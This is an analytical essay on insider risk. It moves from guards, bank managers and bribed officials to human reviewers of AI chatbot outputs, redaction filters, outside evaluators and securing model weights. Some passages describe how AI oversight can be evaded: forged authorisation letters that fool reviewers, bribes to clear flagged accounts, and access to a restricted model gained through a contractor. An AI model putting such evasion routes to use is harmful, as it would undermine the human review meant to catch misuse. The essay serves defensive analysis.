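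Even if Satwant Singh was new, Beant Singh was not. He had guarded Indira Gandhi for a long time, was her favourite, and fired first. He might well have killed her without help. The principal guard who killed Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, in 2011 was not new either. He had been with the family for seven years. Limiting the number of new guards does not protect against a trusted guard who turns.

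According to the Supreme Court of India, both of Gandhi's killers had openly blamed her for the attack on the temple, which might have given them away. The proposal to move all Sikh guards to the perimeter was based on their religion, but if a colleague had reported what these two were saying, their superiors would have had a reason to remove them in particular.

### Two managers and two families

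In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so bribing or threatening one of them would not have been enough. The thieves dressed as policemen, went to both managers' homes, kidnapped their families and forced the two men to help with the robbery, according to Bunn and Sagan.

The robbers threatened both managers on the same night, so neither could act as an independent check on the other. The rule still made the robbery harder, because the gang had to hold two households at once instead of one. Requiring a third manager would have forced the gang to hold a third household, but it would also have put a third family in danger. Choosing the two managers at the last minute from a larger group might have helped more, because the robbers had to know in advance whose families to take.

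Prosecutors later charged one of the two, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and faking his family's kidnapping. He denied it, and a court acquitted him. An employee who is acting under threat may look the same to others as one who is pretending to be. The RAND database includes the case of a Los Angeles bank teller whose friends pretended to force him at gunpoint to open the vault.

Coercion seems to be rare but effective. Hoffman and colleagues thought bribery was a more likely way to get an insider's help, and they found no coerced members in the 12 insider-only conspiracies. But Bunn and Sagan cite an older RAND study of major crimes that found coercion frequently succeeded. Background checks can't do much about this, since a manager who passes them can still be coerced through threats to his family.

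### Counting the guards who stayed loyal

Collections of crimes list thefts by guards but leave out how many guards were working, because nobody writes up a guard who never stole. Without that number, readers can't calculate how often guards steal. Twenty thefts over ten years would be one theft per thousand guards a year if 2,000 guards were working throughout, but one per million if two million were.

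These records also leave out attacks that never happened. Suppose that doubling a guard force raises insider thefts from one a decade to two, and cuts successful attacks by outsiders from five to one. The site is much safer, but a database of insider crimes would record only the extra theft. To find out what an added guard does, researchers would have to compare similar sites with different numbers of guards, or one site before and after a change, and count both insider thefts and outsider attacks.

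The number of known betrayals is too low. Some thefts go unnoticed, and the employers who refused to talk to RAND had suffered crimes they wanted people to forget. Sagan said in the CISAC panel that he and Bunn were amazed how few people at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, knew about its insider cases. He also pointed out that every US military service and intelligence agency has had a major insider case. These cases are a good reason not to feel immune, but they don't show that betrayal is common, because organisations with hundreds of thousands of members would each have had one even if betrayal were extremely rare.

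In September 1989, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that insider sabotage had not been a significant problem at operating US nuclear power plants, according to the agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Design for the Reduction of Vulnerability to Industrial Sabotage*. Controlled access to vital areas and employee screening appeared effective to the staff. The finding predates the hiring of extra guards after the 2001 attacks, so it doesn't show whether those guards helped.

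It also depends on what counts as "significant". An earlier NRC study, which Bunn and Sagan cite, identified 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. The RAND database includes cases in which a mechanic set fire to a wooden shack about 100 feet from a reactor, and two employees damaged nuclear fuel and then held a press conference about poor security. None of these acts seems to have harmed the public, but the same acts might have if the people committing them had had worse intentions.

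The NRC did use one figure with a denominator. To estimate how often saboteurs might cut a plant's outside power, its analysts took a count of three acts of sabotage in 189 reactor-years from a 1976 magazine article and rounded the rate up to 0.02 per reactor per year. If we assume that insiders committed all three acts and that 500 people had access to each reactor, the unrounded rate is about one act a year per 32,000 people with access. Three events are too few for a reliable rate, and a rate per reactor doesn't show whether reactors with more guards had more or less sabotage.

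Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the US Defense Department, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage and related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. The US government reported in 2013 that roughly five million people held or were eligible for a security clearance. If that number averaged three million over the whole period, which is a guess, the rate is about one known spy per million cleared people a year. The true rate would be a little lower, because some of the 209 had no clearance.

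Spies can go undetected for a long time. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. But even if investigators caught only one spy in ten, the true rate would be ten per million a year. At that rate, a team of ten would have a 0.01% chance of including a new spy in a given year. The earlier calculations used 1% per person, a thousand times the adjusted rate.

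The comparison is not quite fair, because the 1% also covered carelessness and being tricked, which espionage cases mostly exclude. Cleared staff have passed background checks, face long prison sentences if they sell secrets, and may never meet a foreign agent. A contractor who answers customers' questions about their money may have passed weaker checks and may be much easier for criminals to find. The espionage rate is therefore a poor guide to a call centre, though it is a plausible figure for deliberate betrayal in a carefully vetted group.

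### Fewer checkpoints, dearer bribes

None of these records shows what happens when the number of guards changes. Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron came closer in *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), a study of lorry drivers in Indonesia. Their surveyors rode on 304 trips in the provinces of Aceh and North Sumatra and watched drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff.

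During the study, the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 police and soldiers from Aceh under a peace agreement with separatist rebels. Many checkpoints on the road disappeared for a reason unrelated to bribery, which makes this close to a natural experiment. A before-and-after comparison within Aceh could still mislead, because the officers who stayed might have differed from those who left. Olken and Barron therefore looked at North Sumatra, which wasn't part of the withdrawal but was also on one of the lorry routes. As checkpoints disappeared in Aceh, officers in North Sumatra charged lorries on that route more.

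Economists would expect this. A trip is worth only so much to a driver, so when many officers each demand a share, each has to accept less. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 checkpoints charge 10 each, for a total of 200. If ten close and the other ten raise their price to 14, the driver pays 140, which is 30% less.

The engine and leak formulas use fixed chances, but the bribe an officer took on the road to Aceh depended on how many others were taking bribes. The closest equivalent among reviewers is a system in which all must approve and any one can hold up a good answer until somebody pays. Adding reviewers would then increase total bribes, but less than proportionally.

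Bribery was routine at these checkpoints, but at a nuclear site or a hospital it may happen once in decades or never. Olken and Barron also measured payments but not protection, so their study doesn't show whether fewer checkpoints let through more weapons or dangerously overloaded lorries. The best evidence on changing the number of trusted staff therefore concerns the size of bribes in a place where nearly everyone expected to pay them.

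### Access and approval for sale

Staff at technology companies hold powers much closer to a reviewer's than a soldier at a roadblock does. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over about a year for improperly taking over users' accounts, in some cases for bribes. They had used an internal tool meant to help users who were locked out. Some of them were contract security guards at Meta's offices. The tool let those guards restore accounts, a form of approval power they didn't need to guard a building. Meta could have removed that risk by taking away their access to the tool, and still kept every guard.

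The support agents whom criminals bribed in the Coinbase breach could see customers' names, addresses and images of identity documents, but they had no approval power and couldn't move anyone's money. The criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay. The breach affected about 69,000 customers. Requiring a second approval on withdrawals by support staff would have made no difference, because the harm began when the agents copied customer records.

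The XZ Utils attacker set out to be added as a maintainer. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker take control of affected computers.

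Adding a second maintainer is a common and sensible remedy when the first is overworked. Collin had seen more than two years of good work from Jia Tan, a longer trial than most employers give. But he had no way to check who Jia Tan was, and Jia Tan could publish a release alone.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident about five weeks after the first of those releases, when he noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He had no role in the project and no power to approve anything. He could investigate because the software was public, so letting a stranger examine it exposed no secrets. A clinic or a bank can't open its files to strangers, so it has to rely on people who already have access to find such problems.

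## Human review of AI outputs: what reviewers see and decide

AI companies can't let strangers browse their users' conversations, but they give reviewers, sometimes hundreds at a time, access to some of them because reading conversations is one way to learn where a chatbot goes wrong. How much risk each reviewer adds depends on how the company chooses the conversations, what it removes from them before review, and what the reviewer's verdict can change.

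### From a user's chat to a reviewer's screen

Companies arrange this work differently, but the path is usually something like this:

| Step | Who gains access | Who gains approval power |
|---|---|---|
| Software or the user selects a conversation | Nobody new, as the company already stores it | Nobody |
| Software removes personal details | Probably the engineers who check its mistakes against the original text | Nobody |
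| The company assigns the conversation to a reviewer | The reviewer and, if he works for a supplier, perhaps its managers and system administrators | Nobody yet |
| The reviewer rates the answer | Nobody new | Nobody, though the rating may influence later versions of the model |
| The reviewer escalates the case | A specialist or manager | That person, for instance over the user's account |
| The reviewer approves or blocks the answer | Nobody new | The reviewer |

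Selection often starts with ordinary conversations that a company wants to learn from. OpenAI may train its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Users who opt out can still share an entire conversation by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. Automated systems also flag conversations that look harmful. Anthropic uses consumers' Claude chats to improve its models only with their permission, but it may still use flagged chats for safety work and to enforce its rules, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

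Flagged chats include threats, confessions and attempted crimes, plus innocent conversations that resembled them, while a random sample presumably contains a lot of recipes and homework. Ten people who read only flagged chats may therefore know more that is worth stealing than a hundred who read random samples. Outsiders also have some control over which chats get flagged, which they don't have over random sampling. Anyone can write something alarming, or click thumbs down, and hope that a reviewer reads the chat.

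Assigning content to a reviewer can add other insiders too. On a help page about consumer data, OpenAI says it may send selected portions of users' content to service providers for annotation and safety work, and that it stores content on its own and its providers' systems around the world. The people who run a provider's computers may then be able to open the same files as the people hired to read them.

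A reviewer who only rates answers can't stop a bad one, because the user already has it. He is like the added person in the first section who can see the material but has no say over its release. His work protects later users, and the benefit can be large, since correcting one recurring error in a popular chatbot changes millions of conversations. The physicians in Utah's first phase, by contrast, decide whether a particular patient's prescription goes out.

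### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, gave the fullest public account of such a programme. Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read a "massive stream" of real ChatGPT prompts and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations. Internal documents showed that they were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Flattery is a serious fault in a chatbot that many people treat as a therapist or friend, and several lawsuits partly blame an earlier model's flattery for users' suicides.

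The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors can also see, above the prompt, a summary of the chatbot's "memories" of the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A reviewer judging an answer about a skin rash might therefore learn that the user lives in Leeds and has been drafting divorce papers.

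Cox saw the internal documents and real users' prompts, so material had already left the review process before he wrote about it. He also quoted someone who works with the prompts and doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Cox didn't identify who supplied the documents. The source could have been a contractor, a supplier's manager or an OpenAI employee, but probably had authorised access and shared some of the material with an outsider.

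This looks like the kind of disclosure that Bostrom and colleagues had trouble classifying. Users learned something about their privacy that many of them would want to know, but at least one more stranger saw a few users' prompts. A summary of the programme without real prompts would have exposed less, though OpenAI could have denied it more easily.

The leak is weak evidence of how often reviewers leak. If Project Lily had 300 reviewers and each had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. At ten in a million, the rate estimated earlier for vetted Americans who become spies, it would be 0.3%. One known leak fits the 1% rate better, but the public knows about Project Lily only because somebody talked. Hagen found the same selection bias in Grimes's three scandals.

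404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page, Constantin reported. In explaining how it trains on users' data, OpenAI mentions steps to reduce personal information but not human readers. It is clearer on its help page about consumer data, where it gives four reasons its staff and service providers may read content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models if the user hasn't opted out. It also says it limits access to people who need it, trains them in privacy first and logs every access.

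Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reported that this applies to users who switch the setting on. Anthropic states that it separates chats from the user's ID before any review and gives access only to a small number of people involved in training. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are describing their own intended process, and neither reports how often it failed.

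Within days of the 404 Media report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled users about privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. 404 Media had given no total for the conversations. In Europe, Constantin noted, the Court of Justice had ruled a year earlier that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. OpenAI therefore can't avoid that duty by hiding usernames. The radio programme Here & Now was still discussing the matter in November, in WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026).

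### What the filter leaves in

The protection for ChatGPT users depends heavily on a model called Privacy Filter. According to OpenAI's announcement of a public version, the model reads a text once and labels eight types of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace each labelled detail with a placeholder.

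The filter found 98.08% of the personal details in a corrected version of a standard test, missing about one in 52. If misses were independent, it would leave at least one personal detail in 18% of conversations that contain ten. At the same miss rate, it would leave about 58,000 details in a million conversations that contain three each.

The filter may do better or worse on real chats than on the test. OpenAI reported that, on specialised text, a small amount of extra training raised the filter's F1 score, which combines missed details with false alarms, from 54% to 96%. So the public version can do badly on unfamiliar material. OpenAI itself uses a specially trained version, but the announcement has no separate figures for that version on ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and does worse with little context, especially in short texts.

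A perfect score wouldn't make conversations anonymous either. None of the filter's eight categories covers an illness, an employer or an affair. A woman who writes that she is the only vet on her island and has just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis has given no name, address or date, but anyone who knows the island could identify her. OpenAI states that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

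Filtering can also hide the mistake that a reviewer is supposed to catch. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample email about a "Q2 rollout" with a product launch on 18 September. September isn't in the second quarter of a calendar year, so a careful assistant might ask whether the date is right. In the filtered version, a placeholder replaces the date, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the assistant had missed anything.

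One alternative is to have contractors invent the conversations. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, described an OpenAI project called Stagecraft at the labelling company Handshake AI, with about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. They adopt a "job persona" based on their experience and write prompts as if asking a colleague to do real work. Handshake reviews their work twice, once using an industry expert, and OpenAI then reviews it a third time. None of them needs to see a ChatGPT user's chat. But invented prompts can't show how a lonely person actually talks to a chatbot, which matters if the aim is to reduce flattery. This project leaked too, since Business Insider obtained its work guidelines.

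Contractors who share their past work can expose other people's secrets. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI asked contractors to upload real files from past jobs after using a special tool to remove confidential and personal information. Legal experts saw a risk in relying on the contractors to recognise what was confidential. A consultant who uploads an old client's spreadsheet is a former insider under CISA's definition, and may unintentionally harm the client.

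### When customers object to the reviewers

Businesses can bargain over who reads their data in a way that individual users can't. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required business customers whose data it had not previously stored to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and each may look harmless alone.

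By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers could open them in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each access. Project Lily's reviewers had much broader access. Customers still objected to Anthropic storing the data at all, however few people could read it. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt them.

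In September, after discussions with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a replacement that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the autumn and, in the meantime, let eligible customers use one of the new models without data storage.

If a bank appoints a reviewer who already handles the same records, no one new sees them. That person also knows the bank's business and can tell a real security test from an attack. This arrangement works well against an outsider using stolen login details, which Anthropic said it had seen and found hard to detect without monitoring. It works less well when the bank itself is misusing the model, because the bank then chooses who investigates. A reviewer at Anthropic would not be paid by the bank, but would be one more person with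 access to its data.

### Leaks, open files and break-ins

OpenAI meant the contractors to read the chats as part of their job. Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked the company and no access control failed, although passing documents to a journalist was a leak. Other cases from 2025 and 2026 involve intended access, careless storage, break-ins or shared credentials, and the number of reviewers matters more in some of these than in others.

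According to Fortune (Smith, 2025), four contract workers whose job was to review conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that people shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They worked through the labelling platforms Outlier and Alignerr, and said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. If they are right, a company can show reviewers less personal data without giving up review, as other companies already do. However, four people are a small sample and may have worked on unusual projects.

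Video is more revealing than text. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Many people in such footage never agreed to any terms, because someone else was wearing the glasses.

Adding a reviewer means that reviewers see more of this kind of material or that one more person sees it. The number of reviewers matters much less when the material is stored carelessly. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs, some describing confidential work for Meta, Google and xAI. Anyone with the link could open them, without having to bribe or trick a reviewer. The fault lay with the permissions, though a large and changing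 workforce may encourage this shortcut, since an open link is easier than managing thousands of individual permissions.

Break-ins depend more on the number of suppliers than on the number of reviewers. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and grade AI models, confirmed a security incident in spring 2026 that it linked to LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software that attackers had tampered with. An intruder who reaches a supplier's central database gets the same files whether 50 people or 500 work there. (More staff do mean more accounts to steal, so the number isn't irrelevant.)

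Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. An AI company with four suppliers then has a 19% chance of at least one. If it divides its conversations equally among the four, each breach exposes a quarter of them, so the expected number of exposed conversations is the same as with one supplier. If all four hold every conversation, perhaps because the company wants to compare their ratings, the expected number is four times as high. Sharing every conversation with all four does catch more reviewer mistakes, because several reviewers rate the same answer.

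Outsiders can also use a contractor's access to reach the model itself. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities, partly by using the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. In this case the worker's access to the model was more useful to the group than anything the worker might have read. Redacting users' data does not reduce this risk, because a reviewer who tests a restricted model has to be able to use it.

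These cases can't be used to calculate a leak rate per reviewer without knowing how many people had access, for how long, and how many leaks their employers found but did not disclose. The labelling companies and their clients would have to supply those numbers.

### An evaluator inside the company

Outside evaluators read the company's secrets rather than its users'. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

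In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

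The best argument for METR's access is what it found in a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) describes this difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

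The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed.

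The argument for redaction is also about safety. Evidence that AI speeds up research may show how to use it that way, and METR can't publish that evidence for regulators and worried citizens without also giving it to rival laboratories. If fast progress is the danger, publishing the details could increase the danger that METR came to measure. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep useful methods from competitors. The same redactions serve both purposes, so an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

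As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know that they have to trust METR on many points.

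How far they should take METR's word is less clear, because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the assessment agreed on the headline estimate, which suggests that some did not. Even the public evidence is ambiguous. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of test results had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained the difference by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

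Another independent reader adds the most when the evidence is ambiguous. If everyone who saw the data would draw the same conclusion, one trustworthy evaluator would be enough. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without informing every competitor. A few more people would then know what Anthropic wants to hide, but telling a few carefully chosen people exposes it much less than publishing it would.

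Redaction doesn't reduce the exposure that METR itself creates, because its staff still know what Anthropic removed from the text. The figure of two and a half full-time staff doesn't show how many people know it, since five people working half time learn as much as five working full time. A few outsiders are a small addition to a company's workforce, but these outsiders saw some of the most informative evidence from several parts of the company gathered in one place, which many employees probably never see. A rival looking for one person to bribe might reasonably prefer an evaluator to an engineer who knows a single project.

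METR could not block a model, but Anthropic could block parts of METR's report. The physician in Utah was in the reverse position. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work, which removes one obvious source of pressure. However, METR needs Anthropic's permission to come back, and an evaluator that expects to ask for access again has a reason to be polite, even if nobody mentions it.

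### Which decisions are worth buying

Access can attract a thief who wants data. A reviewer's judgement attracts different people, depending on what it controls.

| Decision | Who might want to change it | What one corrupt reviewer could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a chatbot's answer | A company or government that wants favourable answers about itself | A slight change in the training data |
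| Clearing a flagged conversation | The fraudster, hacker or spy who wrote it | Continued use of the account |
| Approving a prescription renewal | A patient, or someone who resells the drug | One prescription |
| Judging a developer's progress or risks | The developer, its rivals or its investors | A different published conclusion, if colleagues don't object |

Most individual ratings are hardly worth a bribe. If 300 reviewers produce a million ratings, each contributes about 3,300, or a third of one percent. A drug company that bribed one of them would get only a few ratings of answers about its products. But if 1,000 of the million ratings concern one medicine, and the AI company sends them all to its only pharmacist, a single bribe would buy every human rating on the subject. The person who writes the rating guidelines is worth even more to bribe, because honest reviewers will follow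 those guidelines.

Bribing a reviewer to clear a flag is a better purchase, because one decision gives the buyer exactly what he wants. A criminal group in the middle of a profitable fraud might pay well to keep its account. But it would have to find the right reviewer, and it could instead open another account with a stolen identity, an option that limits what a bribe is worth in ordinary cases. A group that had spent months getting access to a restricted model would have more reason to pay, because it couldn't replace that access so easily.

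The value of a prescription depends mostly on the drug. Utah's pilot excludes controlled substances, which have the highest resale prices, so hardly anyone has a reason to bribe a physician to renew blood pressure tablets. If the state later allowed opioids, the same physicians with the same approval power would become much more attractive targets for bribery. The organisation can lower this risk by choosing which decisions its reviewers make, without changing its staff.

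An evaluator's verdict may be the most valuable of the four, because investors, regulators and rivals all care whether a leading company has crossed a warning threshold. But several people usually share the work, and the company can contest a false conclusion with its own data, though it would have less reason to contest a falsely reassuring one.

Reviewers seem fairly easy to find for someone who wants to approach them. In his article, Cox asked people who review prompts at OpenAI and Anthropic to contact him from a device that didn't belong to their employer. He wanted information in the public interest, but a criminal could post a fake job advertisement for people with the same experience and wait for replies. A programme with hundreds of contractors has many more people who might answer than a team of ten.

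Deceiving a reviewer can be easier than bribing one, because the reviewer reads whatever the user writes and the user doesn't need to know who the reviewer is. For example, a hacker can begin a conversation by claiming to run an authorised security test and quoting a forged letter from the client. If a filter replaces the client's name and phone number with placeholders, the reviewer can't call the client to check. A second reviewer who sees the same filtered text may be fooled by the same letter.

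There is no well-documented public case of anyone bribing or threatening someone who reviews AI outputs to change a rating, clear a flag or alter an evaluation. In the closest cases, bribed support staff at Coinbase and Meta sold customer records and account access. These cases show that criminals find and pay people in similar jobs, but not what a changed AI rating would sell for or whether anybody has tried to buy one. The absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because a bribed approval looks like an ordinary mistake, with no missing money or stolen file to reveal it.

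Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Many employers already send staff fake phishing emails and count how many click. An AI company could similarly put forged credentials in test conversations and compare how often one reviewer accepts them with how often two do. Bribery is harder to test, because honest people who received a fake offer of money might stop trusting the company.

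## Rules that limit what one reviewer can see or do

Nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI outputs sell an approval, but organisations still have to decide what each reviewer may open and release. Their written rules reflect what people with long experience of insiders believe works, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. In the IAEA's guidance, "should" indicates an international consensus on good practice, and the agency acknowledges that measures for preventing insider threats are hard to evaluate quantitatively.

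Staff also break rules. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, describe guards in the United States and Russia who patrolled with no ammunition in their guns or switched off intrusion detectors. In January 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that a security contractor had cheated in mock attacks at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Managers told the guards the attack plans, the best guards went on duty, and guards tampered with the monitoring equipment. Bunn had hoped to learn from exercises like these how a guard force's size affects its performance.

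### Two people in a no-lone zone

The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) bars anyone from being alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon or its critical components, an area it calls a no-lone zone. The two-person rule is meant to prevent and detect incorrect or unauthorised acts by a lone individual, so it covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

Both members of a two-person team must hold a reliability certification, have completed safety training, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people who each have only interim certification can't form a team. The person who controls entry to the zone can't count as the partner of someone inside it, presumably because the entry controller can't see what the person inside is doing.

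A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not he did. The Air Force can therefore count violations long before a weapon is missing or damaged. A review team could similarly count how often someone opened a record without having a case to review.

The Air Force sometimes splits knowledge instead of posting a second person. During some maintenance at missile sites, one qualified person may watch a door alone if it has two combination locks and nobody knows both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team also puts a numbered seal on the door and checks the number with somebody off site. The extra layers make sense because seals can be weak. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide cites a study of 120 types of seal in common use, all of which could be defeated in about five minutes on average without being detected by the usual inspections.

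The two-person rule doesn't stop two people who agree to break it. Bunn mentions that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule but doesn't give a reason. With three people, two conspirators still have to recruit or overpower the third. If one person has to leave, the two who remain still satisfy the two-person rule. The Air Force lets one member of a team of more than two go briefly out of sight, for instance to a lavatory, if he can't reach the weapon from there. But adding a third person means that 50% more people learn the weapon's routines.

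It is unclear how well Russian units follow their rule. In *The Security of Russia's Nuclear Arsenal*, Ball (2012) warned against uncritically accepting the Russian military's assurances that its weapons are secure.

The IAEA thinks two-person teams fail when the partners become complacent, for example through long friendship, and it advises managers to rotate them. Schikora's Munich experiment, where fixed pairs of officials often talked each other into a corrupt deal, gives this advice some support. But rotation also introduces a corrupt employee to more colleagues, one of whom may be willing to help. Rotation works best if partners don't know in advance when they will be paired again.

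### Only what the job needs

Most insider rules are less drastic than a no-lone zone. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends two complementary principles. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete a theft or fraud alone. Least privilege gives each person only the access their job requires.

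In one of their cases, an organisation had not separated duties, so its executive director could both write cheques and edit the accounts. He paid himself, entered regular suppliers as the recipients, and altered the bank statements to match. A court ordered him to repay $400,000. The false entries would have been much harder to hide if somebody else had received the statements directly from the bank.

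In another case, duties were separated, but the people who held them were corrupt. A clerk at a motor vehicle department and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years, for $800 to $1,600 each. One insider took the money in the car park and another processed the applicant indoors. The guide also recommends designing audits so that auditors can't collude.

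The guide draws on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents, but it includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found him liable. Like the records of guards who stole, these cases can show how insiders got around a rule but not how many crimes the rule prevented.

Organisations often give people the access they need for a new job without removing what they had for the old one, so a reviewer who becomes a trainer may still be able to open last year's queue. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking permissions whenever somebody changes roles and at least once a year. They also warn that staff can easily get around a separation that exists only as a policy. The Nevada bank whose vault manager came back at night had that kind of policy. Software that blocks the release of an answer until there is a second approval is harder to ignore, though whoever maintains the software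 could change it.

These rules are harder for small organisations to follow. A clinic with three employees may not have a second person qualified to check a prescription, and splitting the work too finely can stop it from getting done.

The IAEA would also let a person enter a critical area only during his own shifts. It would repeat background checks more often and more thoroughly for people who could do more damage, such as network administrators, than for people in human resources. If an employee's circumstances change, the site might reduce his access until it has assessed him again.

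That last measure may discourage honesty. A reviewer who expects to lose his access if he admits to gambling debts has a good reason to hide them, and keeping them secret makes him easier to blackmail. The IAEA also suggests offering help to employees in financial or personal difficulty, which gives them a reason to come forward.

Continued vetting depends on somebody acting on the results. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide cites a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, which found that 97% had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand and that their organisations had ignored the signs. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many employees who cause concern go on to commit sabotage. If one employee in ten worries a colleague at some point and one in 10,000 becomes a saboteur, about 1,000 people will cause concern for every saboteur. (Both rates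 are invented.) A manager can talk to all of them but can't sensibly dismiss them all.

### Two people for the model itself

AI companies apply the same ideas to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and let fewer people access the weights. The report also defines five levels of security. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and one at the fourth can probably stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

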